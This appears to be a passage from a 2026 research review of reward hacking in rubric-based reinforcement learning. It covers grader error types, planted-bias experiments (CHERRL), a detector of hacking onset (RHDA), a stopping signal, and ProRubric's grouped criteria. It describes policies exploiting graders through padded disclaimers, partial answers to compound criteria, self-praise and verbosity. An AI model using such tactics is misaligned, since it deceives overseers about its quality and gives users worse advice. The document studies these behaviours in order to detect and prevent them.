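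Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 applying the physicians' criteria.

| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The score peaked at step 200 with the weak grader, and the policy then lost about a fifth of its gain. With the strong grader, the score rose until step 350 and then stayed about level. The decline with the weak grader is overoptimization in the sense of Gao and colleagues, caused by the grader's errors. The loss was small, though, and the final policy trained with the weak grader was still well ahead of the untrained model.

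The researchers ran each setting only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. They did repeat the medical experiment with the weak grader on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These larger policies earned higher scores from the panel but did not rely less on the grader's mistakes. Their exploitation rates also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

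### How one wrong credit changes what the policy learns

GRPO reinforces an answer if it scores above the average for its prompt and discourages it if it scores below. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) points out that wrongly crediting an answer for one criterion can therefore reverse an update. Suppose four answers to a prompt score 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, for an average of 0.5, but the grader gave one of the top two 0.2 for a criterion it does not meet. GRPO reinforces that answer because it is 0.1 above average. Graded correctly, it would score 0.4, below the new average of 0.45, and GRPO would discourage it.

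If the grader makes the same mistake whenever an answer contains a certain kind of sentence, the policy learns to write that kind of sentence more often.

In October 2026, Fan and Yoon also found that reward and quality moved in opposite directions. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. A panel of three stronger models also scored the answers, crediting a criterion only if all three agreed that the answer met it. With both graders, the training reward rose while the panel's score fell.

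### Three kinds of grader error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and all four graders' explanations, then wrote one sentence about what the training grader had failed to check, without mentioning the topic. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three main kinds of error. The examples below are invented.

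- *Part of a compound criterion.* The grader gives full credit when the answer meets only some of the requirements. A criterion reads "advises stopping ibuprofen and explains the risk to the kidneys", and the answer advises stopping ibuprofen but never mentions the kidneys. The same error occurs when a criterion asks for three examples and the answer gives two.
- *Content inferred but not stated.* The grader fills in something that the answer only suggests. A criterion reads "states that the patient must not drive after sedation", and the answer says only that it would be sensible to bring a friend. This group also includes claims without the explanation that the criterion requires.
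- *Loose matching.* The grader accepts a related idea, or any mention of the right topic, in place of the specific claim. A criterion reads "identifies iron deficiency as the likely cause", and the answer discusses low vitamin B12.

Fan and Yoon describe a real case of inferred content. A patient asked how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule depended on the region. The rubric required the policy to ask where the patient lived. The policy's answer said only that guidelines vary by region, but the grader marked the criterion as met.

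All three kinds of error favor an answer that touches on many topics but makes few specific claims. A vague sentence about kidney health takes less knowledge to write than a correct explanation of how ibuprofen harms the kidneys, and a lenient grader gives both the same credit. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak grader and 2.8 times with the strong one. Length alone does not prove exploitation, since a longer answer can also properly meet more criteria.

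The strong grader made fewer mistakes, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions with both graders. A fix aimed at one kind, such as splitting compound criteria into separate ones, should therefore help with either grader. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the diagnoses and was also on the panel, so it was explaining disagreements on which it had already given a verdict.

Human labels provide some independent support. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people check 2,458 criteria on long research reports and records of coding agents at work, then compared their labels with the verdicts of 18 language models. They read through the mistakes of leading models and found two main kinds. One was giving full credit for partial satisfaction. The other was adding requirements that the criterion did not contain, such as a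 particular wording. This second error withholds credit, so it does not appear in a count of undeserved credits, but it could still distort training by discouraging good answers.

### Deciding when to stop without a second grader

Calculating the exploitation rate requires three expensive models to regrade answers throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a cheaper signal that uses no grader at all. They call it the self-internalization gap, and it relies on the fact that a policy can write much better answers when it is shown the rubric. At a given checkpoint, the calculation has four steps:

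1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write an answer to the prompt.
2. Record the average log probability per token that the policy gives this answer with the rubric in view.
3. Remove the rubric and record the average log probability that the same policy gives the same answer.
4. Subtract the value with the rubric from the value without it.

The result is normally negative. It moves toward zero as the policy becomes more likely to write, without the rubric, the answer it would write with it. Suppose a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The result is log(0.40/0.50), or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.46, the result rises to −0.08. If the policy then learns phrases that the grader rewards but that it would not use when following the rubric, that probability may drop to 0.43, and the result falls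 to −0.15. A developer would keep the checkpoint with the result closest to zero.

This only makes sense if the answers written with the rubric are good and stay good. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel gave those answers an average score of 0.81, and the average was at least 0.75 at every checkpoint. Without the rubric, the policy never scored above 0.38.

For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, the gap was smallest at the checkpoint where the panel's score peaked. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap was smallest at step 325, while the panel's score peaked at step 400. Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gap would have given a panel score at most 0.13 points below the peak, on a 100-point scale. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have given a score 0.45 to 1.81 points below the peak, because that reward was always highest near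 the end of training.

The gap and the panel's score also correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that rise together for most of a run will be strongly correlated. The matching peaks are better evidence, but they come from only a few runs. Longer answers do not explain the result. If they did, the gap should have closed most with the weak grader, whose policies grew the most verbose, but in those runs it stopped closing and widened again.

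Stopping at the right time made little difference in these experiments because the panel's score had not fallen far by the end. The signal would matter more in a run that continued well past its peak. It also does not identify which criteria the policy is exploiting, and it cannot detect omissions from the rubric because it treats the rubric as the target.

### Planting a known bias

Real graders have many weaknesses at once, and nobody knows exactly when a policy begins to use one of them. To create cases with a known answer, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL, which plants a bias in the reward. One grader scores an answer against its rubric as usual. Another looks for a single irrelevant feature, and the reward adds a bonus when it finds that feature:

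training reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

If the feature is self-praise, a self-praising answer with a clean score of 0.5 receives 1.0, more than an honest answer with a clean score of 0.9. The researchers can plot the clean score separately to see when the two measures diverge. Two of the researchers checked the clean grader by scoring answers from 24 training steps themselves, and their scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

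They tried four biases: particular words or stock phrases, a warm closing tone, self-praise, and a fixed three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on prompts from HealthBench and, separately, from VerInstruct, a dataset of detailed instructions. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. It failed to do so with the warm tone on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench, probably because it rarely wrote such answers in the first place.

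Training on HealthBench prompts without a planted bias raised a policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the score instead fell from 42.8 to 36.1.

### When policies find a bias

Wang and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which the training reward had diverged from the clean score and the planted feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the step that came up most often. Onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478.

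To explain the differences, the researchers looked at the first 60 steps of each run, before any hacking, and calculated an odds ratio. This is the odds that a good answer contains the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer does. For example, if 20 percent of good answers and 25 percent of poor answers contain it, the odds are 0.25 and 0.33, and the ratio is 0.75. The last column of the table shows where their detector placed the onset of hacking.

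| Planted bias | Prompts | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Stock phrase | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

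Policies began exploiting a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers. Ordinary training reinforces such a feature along with the good answer, so the policy produces it more often and has more chances to receive the bonus. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the policy took much longer to exploit the bonus for it. The pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests that a short trial run can show no problem even if the grader has a serious weakness that a longer run would uncover.

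Chance also affects whether a policy exploits a grader error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, notes that a consistent grading error is harmless until the policy produces the kind of answer that triggers it. In one experiment it summarizes, a policy found wrong answers that its grader accepted, most of them empty, and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs.

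### Detecting the onset from training logs

The detector in the table, RHDA, is a language model agent with tools for reading answers, counting phrases and running code. It compares early and late answers, proposes a trick the policy may have learned, and narrows down when that trick became common. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bonus. Wang and colleagues compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that read three answers, along with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

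| Detector | Total error over six runs (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 |
| Simple monitor | 217 (three runs) | 3 |
| Simple monitor that also saw scores | 300 (three runs) | 3 |

A trick is hard to recognize in a single answer because one friendly closing line looks normal. It becomes obvious when nearly every answer ends the same way and earlier answers did not, which is why detectors that compared training steps did better. Showing the simple monitor the total scores did not help.

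The ranking of the other agents is less certain. Claude Opus was off by 274 steps in total, 180 of them in one run. The researchers had also used at least one of the six runs while developing RHDA, which may have improved RHDA's result.

A bigger weakness is that every run in the test contained hacking, so a detector that raised an alarm on every training run would also have missed none. The false-alarm rate is unknown because the researchers did not report how the detectors handled the two runs in which the policy never found the bias.

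RHDA was also better at detecting when a trick appeared than at identifying what it was. In the HealthBench run with the stock phrase "feel free", it found the phrase but labeled the problem as answers getting longer. When the researchers ran RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, it labeled the problem in the same run as self-praise.

Planted biases are easier to find than many real grader errors because they leave a repeated phrase or format in the text. An answer that meets half of a compound criterion leaves no such pattern, and the missing half differs from prompt to prompt. RHDA's success therefore does not show that it could find the errors Mahmoud and colleagues cataloged. CHERRL also does not test whether rule-level scores help with detection, because no detector received separate verdicts and the planted bonus went to the whole answer rather than to any one criterion.

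### What rule-level scores add to a diagnosis

Suppose an answer's reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8 during training, but a stronger judge still gives it 0.6. With separate verdicts for each criterion, a developer can see that the extra 0.2 came from the criterion about kidney risk, look at what the grader accepted as evidence, and check whether it makes the same mistake on other prompts. A single score would not show where the increase came from. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort grader errors into kinds only because each error belonged to a particular criterion.

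Separate verdicts can also reveal errors that run mostly in one direction. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a grader with recall of 0.70 for brevity but only 0.14 for verbosity, so it flagged most answers that were too short but few that were too long. An overall accuracy figure would hide that difference, but a policy could exploit it during training by writing longer answers.

None of this makes the reward harder to game. The policies trained with the weak grader exploited its verdicts even though it judged every criterion separately throughout training. Separate verdicts show where a policy exploits the grader only when a developer compares them with more accurate ones. DeepMind's breakdown of Sparrow by rule relied on human raters for this. *Rubric Dropout* uses a stronger language model to calculate the share of criteria that the training grader accepts and the stronger model rejects, a measure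 similar to the exploitation rate.

A better grader is not always available. Peng and colleagues scored graders by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria a grader accepts and the share of unmet criteria it rejects. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader in the medical experiment, scored 88.9 percent on research reports but only 77.1 percent on coding-agent records, which are about seven times as long. The best model on the coding records scored 89.4 percent, close to the human annotators' 90.5 percent. A developer using that model to grade coding records would have little to check it against except careful human work.

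A stronger grader may also repeat the errors it is supposed to catch. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examines the most confident mistakes of a cheap classifier that marks rubric criteria. Language models gave the same wrong verdict in 96 percent of those cases, compared with about 50 percent expected if the errors were independent, and more expensive models from the same companies repeated the mistakes. In contrast, Peng and colleagues found that the mistakes of their three leading graders overlapped by only 16 percent on research reports and 21 percent on coding records, so each grader could catch many of the others' errors.

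The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If overlap means the mistakes two graders share as a fraction of all the mistakes either makes, independent graders with the same error rates would overlap by only about 4 and 7 percent. The leading graders therefore share more errors than chance would produce, but far from all of them. A panel of graders from several developers will catch many criteria that were wrongly credited, but an answer can still fail a criterion that every grader on the panel accepts.

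Fan and Yoon tested graders without relying on a better grader's verdict. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything in each answer that met a particular criterion, leaving the general statements in place. A grader that relies on the required content should then withdraw the credit, but GPT-4o-mini kept 82.0 percent of its credits and GPT-5.4-mini kept 69.8 percent. When Fan and Yoon instead deleted general statements and left the required content alone, GPT-4o-mini kept 93.1 percent and GPT-5.4-mini kept 95.0 percent.

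Some of the original answers may never have contained the required content, so the high figures could include answers that were already wrong as well as answers that became wrong through editing. The grader should not have given credit in either case. The test still needs a capable model to make the deletions, though removing a stated fact is probably easier than deciding whether an ambiguous answer meets a criterion. It also needs separate criteria, because a single overall score doesn't specify which content to delete.

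All of these methods start from a list of criteria. They can't compare verdicts or remove content for a criterion that nobody wrote, so a policy could have an exploitation rate of zero and still write worse answers.

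## May 2026: answers that meet the rules and get worse

Mahmoud and colleagues found such answers in the medical run with the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. The exploitation rate stayed low, so the grader was mostly right when it gave new credit. The final policy met many more criteria than the untrained model, but judges who compared the two models' answers without seeing the rubric usually preferred the untrained model's.

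### One panel, two verdicts

The three frontier models that had regraded the criteria also compared the trained policy's answers to 500 prompts with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. Because the same models judged both times, a difference in the judges' ability cannot explain the reversal.

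After removing ties, the researchers had 432 prompts left. On 304 of them (70 percent), the panel chose the trained policy when it had the rubric and the untrained model when it didn't. The reverse happened on only 8 prompts.

When the judges worked without the rubric, they also rated every answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. They saw each pair in both orders, which cancels any preference for the answer that comes first.

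| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

(The changes come from unrounded averages.) All three judges rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but worse overall.

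The decline was smaller in science than in medicine. With the strong grader, the overall rating fell by 0.31 points in science and 0.95 in medicine. With the weak grader, it fell by 1.65 points in science and 2.26 in medicine. Better grading prevented more than half of the decline in both subjects, but not all of it. In science, the policy trained with the strong grader won 37.6 percent of comparisons with the untrained model.

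The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained policy on 68 percent of prompts when it judged with the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 57 percent when it judged without them. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

### What the criteria reward

To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify the 12,956 rubric criteria for the 500 prompts. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Absence criteria, which penalize faults such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule, carried 8.6 percent. Criteria that fit neither group carried the rest.

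| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Clear style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| No errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
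| No forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The largest gain came from safety disclaimers. A policy can add "consult your doctor" to almost any medical answer without using any details of the case. Specific statements, which require more knowledge, improved much less.

Under these weights, faults had little effect on the policy's score. On a 100-point scale, gains on presence criteria raised the average score by about 13.4 points, and losses on absence criteria lowered it by about 0.2. If the trained policy had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points, about a third of what it gained by adding content.

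As answers grew longer during training, they contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). Meeting absence criteria had no clear relationship with length.

### Why faults are harder to list

Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn. A rubric can cover the main advice in a few lines, including cooling the burn under running water for 20 minutes. To cover the faults, it would have to forbid advising ice, butter, toothpaste or popping the blisters, as well as every false claim about infection or scarring and true but useless additions, such as a history of burn treatment. Whoever writes the rubric has to guess which of these faults will occur, and the likely faults change as the policy learns.

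A presence criterion can catch some errors. If an answer says to cool the burn for 20 seconds, it fails the criterion that asks for 20 minutes. But if the answer gives the correct time and then recommends putting butter on the burn, it still meets that criterion.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this gap by having a language model insert one medical error into an otherwise unchanged answer, then scoring both versions against the same rubric. Clinical reviewers checked a sample of the errors and judged in 80 percent of their reviews that the error would change a diagnosis or treatment. On three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench, the two versions often received the same score. In one case, the score barely changed when the error made a dose a hundred times too high.

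The rubrics worked best when a criterion checked the specific fact altered by the error. They often missed errors that no criterion covered. Farrow and colleagues improved detection by adding criteria for known kinds of error, but they had to specify those kinds in advance, and the new criteria also flagged some of the original answers. Their experiment shows that rubrics miss serious errors, but because they did not train a policy, it does not show that training would produce such errors.

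Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics listed faults as "pitfalls". When they removed all the pitfalls, the policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 percent. They suggest that language models write weak pitfalls because writing good ones requires predicting how the policy will fail. Some pitfalls also encourage longer answers. For example, the one in their sodium bicarbonate rubric penalizes an answer for not mentioning the risks of correcting acidosis too quickly, so the policy can avoid the penalty by adding a sentence.

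### An answer that meets the letter of its criteria

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same starting model on the same medical prompts with a different grader. In one prompt, a user describes a bad cough that lasted all winter, went away for a couple of months, and returned in hot, rainy weather. The user asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a cough medicine for it.

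The trained policy answers yes, lists several kinds of medicine, and signs off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen. It then adds a list of emergency symptoms, explains allergies again, and goes through the medicines three more times before stopping mid-sentence. The table compares this answer with three criteria invented for this report in the style of such rubrics.

| Criterion | How the answer meets it | How it misses the purpose |
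|---|---|---|
| Names an over-the-counter allergy medicine | It recommends cetirizine in four separate places, along with many alternatives. | It never says which medicine to try first. |
| Advises seeing a doctor if the cough persists | It gives this advice three times. | The cough has already lasted a whole winter, so the user needs to hear that this is reason enough to go. |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | It lists seven signs of a severe allergic reaction. | Most of them have little to do with a cough that comes and goes over months. |

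A grader that credits all three criteria is correct, because the answer contains what each one requires and none of them penalizes repetition or advice that ignores the user's situation.

A rubric can miss a false statement in the same way. In a physics problem, the policy had to calculate the work done by the force field F = (−y, x) on a particle moving once around the unit circle. It correctly found 2π, then added a "verification" step that wrongly called the field conservative, which would make the work around any closed curve zero. It noted the contradiction and kept 2π as its answer. A rubric that checks only for the correct method and result would give this solution full marks despite the false step.

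Better criteria can narrow the gap between what a rubric rewards and what the user wants. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes "improve my Spanish". A rubric based on a literal reading of the request rewards lists of beginner vocabulary, although someone who wants to improve probably knows the basics already. The project's rubric writers therefore read several model answers and restate what the user wants and why before writing criteria. This helps them reward the right content, but they still cannot anticipate every fault.

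### Testing the explanation

Mahmoud and colleagues did not vary the balance between presence and absence criteria, so their evidence for its effect is correlational. They compared each prompt only with itself at different stages of training, which keeps hard prompts from distorting the correlations. But answer length, the number of claims and the number of satisfied criteria all rose during training, so they would correlate even if the presence criteria had not caused the answers to grow.

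They suggested two experiments that could test the cause. One would give absence criteria more weight, and the other would add new absence criteria. Ryu and colleagues tried both. GPT-5.4 compared the trained policies' answers with the untrained model's, using the same instructions as in the original experiment and no rubric.

| Reward | Win rate, medical test set | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
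| Original rubric | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| More weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 18.5% |

Neither change came close to fixing the problem, so the low weight of the absence criteria cannot be the whole explanation. If the rubric omits the faults that matter, giving more weight to the faults it lists should help little, which is what happened. The failure of the two general criteria is harder to explain, because they required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They may have had too little influence among some 26 other criteria, or the grader may have judged them badly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes instead that adding up the criteria lets extra content make up for faults.

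The original experiment was also weak because the researchers trained only one policy in each setting. The medical result has held up in other runs, though its size varies. With the original rubric, the policy Ryu and colleagues trained did even worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a test with another starting model, three training seeds and two judges that saw no rubric. In medicine, one judge preferred the untrained model in 66 percent of the comparisons it decided, and the other in 94 percent.

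The judges' preference for short answers is a more serious concern. Their instructions told them to rate conciseness, count false claims, and rank a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The factual correctness score depended on the number of errors, with 5 points for one or two and 3 for three or four. An answer with 1 false claim out of 10 would therefore score higher than one with 3 out of 30, although both are 90 percent accurate.

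Across training, meeting presence criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.008). The fall in factual correctness may therefore have happened mainly because the policy made more claims, without each one becoming less reliable. A patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false statements.

Win rates can also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues repeated some comparisons with judge instructions from another project, and one policy's win rate rose from 20.7 to 88.6 percent. That policy had trained on a reward that combined the rubric with a list of possible faults for each prompt, and its answers were nearly three times as long as the untrained model's. They did not report the second test for policies trained on the rubric alone, so it is unclear whether the reversal would still occur with different instructions.

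Judges can disagree sharply about the same answers. In the science comparisons in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90 percent of the cases it decided, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 1 percent. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked for redundancy separately, it failed nearly all the trained model's answers that it had preferred. In its comparisons, their completeness had apparently outweighed their extra length. In creative and practical writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model.

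One reason to value brevity in medical answers comes from physicians rather than from a language model's preferences. One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." Physicians wrote in the criteria for this case that wordy or indirect advice to seek emergency care could distract the user from getting it. A rubric-trained policy's reply was 10,890 characters long, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged that the reply failed this criterion. However, the judges in all these comparisons were language models, and a test with doctors or patients would be stronger evidence. The reversal is well supported for medical answers and uncertain for science, and it did not appear for writing.

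### An overall judgment as a check and as a reward

More accurate grading could not have exposed this failure, because an answer could get worse even when every criterion was graded correctly. The judges found it by considering the whole answer, including faults that the criteria did not list. Sparrow's developers had similarly used their general harm rule to find harms that their specific rules missed.

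This is a good reason to keep an overall judgment as a check, but it does not show that the judgment would make a better reward. The policy had never trained against the judges' overall verdicts, so it had no chance to learn their weaknesses. If developers used those verdicts as the reward, the policy could learn to exploit the judges' errors, as in the gold-reward experiments of 2022, and the developers would need another independent measure to detect the problem.

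Ryu and colleagues trained a policy on overall preferences. A grader compared each answer with the untrained model's answer and gave a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The table shows the results on the medical test set.

| Model | Win rate against untrained model | Share of rubric weight earned | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 22.6% | 2,432 |
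| Trained on the rubric | 3.1% | 35.7% | 9,195 |
| Trained on overall preference | 65.4% | 27.5% | 3,584 |

Training on the overall preference produced answers that the judge preferred much more often, but they included less of the content that the rubric asked for. The win rate favors this method because the policy was trained to beat the untrained model, and the win rate measures how often it did. The grader was also instructed to consider the rubric, unnecessary content and factual errors, so the result shows the value of a single verdict that weighs content against faults. It is little evidence about an overall impression formed without criteria.

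Gunjal and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on HealthBench's criteria, where policies trained with prompt-specific rubrics beat one trained on overall ratings alone. Each kind of reward did better on the test that most resembled it. A developer who trains on a rubric can learn more from periodic overall judgments than from another rubric score, as long as those judgments are not used in the reward. Changing the judge's instructions can turn a clear loss into a clear win, so the developer should also choose those instructions before seeing the results.

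## June to September 2026: how adding up rule scores invites gaming

Ryu and colleagues changed medical rubrics, but this did little to stop trained answers from getting worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, attributes the decline to compensation, in which meeting easier criteria makes up for missing an important one. To test this, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion and changed how they converted the grader's judgments into a reward.

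### What each criterion pays

Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion i, and wᵢ the weight of that criterion. If all the weights are positive, a summed reward has the expected value

expected reward = (w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

Raising pᵢ therefore increases the reward at a fixed rate, equal to the criterion's share of the total weight. This rate doesn't depend on how hard the criterion is or what else the answer gets right. In a medical rubric, correctly deciding whether a patient needs emergency care may add as much to the reward as reminding them to drink water. A small model can write the reminder every time but often gets the decision wrong, so training can raise the reward more easily through reminders than through better decisions.

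The alternative is to divide the criteria into groups and credit a group only when the answer meets everything in it. If the answer meets each criterion independently of the others, a criterion in group k pays

(weight of group k / total weight) × (product of the other probabilities in the group)

Suppose six criteria of equal weight form two groups of three. In one group, the policy meets one hard criterion with probability 0.3 and two easy ones with probability 0.9 each. The table shows the reward per unit of probability.

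| Criterion | Under a sum | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (0.3) | 1/6 = 0.167 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 |
| Each easy one (0.9) | 1/6 = 0.167 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.135 |

The hard criterion now yields three times as much reward as an easy one. If the policy met the hard criterion only 2 percent of the time, each easy criterion would yield 0.009. But grouping gives almost no signal about how to improve when a policy does badly on the whole group. If all three probabilities were 0.1, each criterion would yield 0.005.

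The researchers' full method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. The model rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends with a failure clause, a condition that fails the group regardless of the rest of the answer. In one example, the prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups, covering the emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. The emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

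A high score in one group can still make up for a low score in another, because the group scores are added. The emergency group has 59 of the 233 points in this rubric, so an answer that fails it can still earn 75 percent of the reward. For comparison, an answer that leaves out the list of urgent warning signs loses only 10 points, or 4 percent, under the plain sum.

### Higher coverage, worse decisions

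The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts for 300 steps, with three random seeds and no KL penalty. Doubao-mini graded the answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the final policies on two measures from HealthBench. Rubric coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate physicians' criteria that the researchers kept out of training. These cover whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

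Training on the sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. When the researchers repeated the runs and saved checkpoints, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. Appropriateness also fell by more than half for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5.

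DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a reasonable judge because it agrees with physicians' labels nearly as well as the average physician does (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 score). A judge from the same model family as the training grader recorded a much larger gain in coverage, 17.7 points, and a loss of only 8.2 points in appropriateness, so a developer who relied on it would have underestimated the problem.

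### Same criteria, different rewards

The controls below all use Qwen3-4B and the same medical prompts. The ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 32.1 |
| Sum, shorter answers | 27.1 ± 1.8 | 30.4 |
| Sum, new weights | 25.3 ± 1.5 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 ± 3.6 | 33.8 |
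| Same criteria, whole list scored at once | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 ± 2.7 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42 percent shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the decline. The new weights tripled the points for critical criteria, gave none for formatting or duplicate criteria, and slightly penalized needless tests. They did not help either, because each criterion was still worth a fixed number of points.

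Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third. The gain ranged from 3.5 to 14.5 points across seeds, so its size is uncertain.

Implicit scoring, which Gunjal and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores the whole list at once and recovered slightly more, 10.7 points. The 8B policy scored 47.6 with this reward, compared with 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the sum. One overall judgment therefore did about as well as strict grouping with the same criteria. Two variants of ProRubric also suggest that strictness is not essential. The appropriateness score was 36.3 with partial credit for each group and 36.9 with everything merged into a single group.

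When the prompts and criteria were the same, a reward that scored each rule separately and added the results was easier to game than one overall score. The grader giving the overall score still read about 30 written criteria, so it differed from an ordinary single-score reward model. Rewarding each item separately can therefore undo part of the benefit of telling the grader what to look for. Developers could still collect separate verdicts to diagnose problems while training on the overall score.

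These controls change more than how scores are combined. In the grouped version, the grader reads several criteria and returns one verdict on all of them, rather than separate verdicts that are then multiplied. A grader that rates the whole list can also mark an answer down for faults that no criterion mentions. A cleaner test of compensation would collect one set of verdicts for each answer and compute both their sum and their product.

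An overall score also carries less information about each rule. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) informally estimates that when a grader compares two answers on ten equally weighted criteria, one overall comparison carries about a hundredth as much information about a particular criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone. The medical policies show no sign of this loss, since whole-list scoring gave higher coverage than adding up rule scores. Merging ProRubric into one group did show a related problem. In about two thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compared, every answer got the same reward, which gave the policy nothing to learn from, and coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups.

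Further experiments tested whether the training data or too little KL regularization could explain the drop in appropriateness. Fine-tuning the model on answers released with the rubric data, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the data did no harm without the summed reward. A KL penalty of 0.04 brought appropriateness back to 49.3 for the policy trained on the summed reward, but coverage was only 28.4 because the policy had barely moved from the original model. At a penalty of 0.01, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the summed reward. Grouping and a moderate KL penalty thus worked better together than either did alone.

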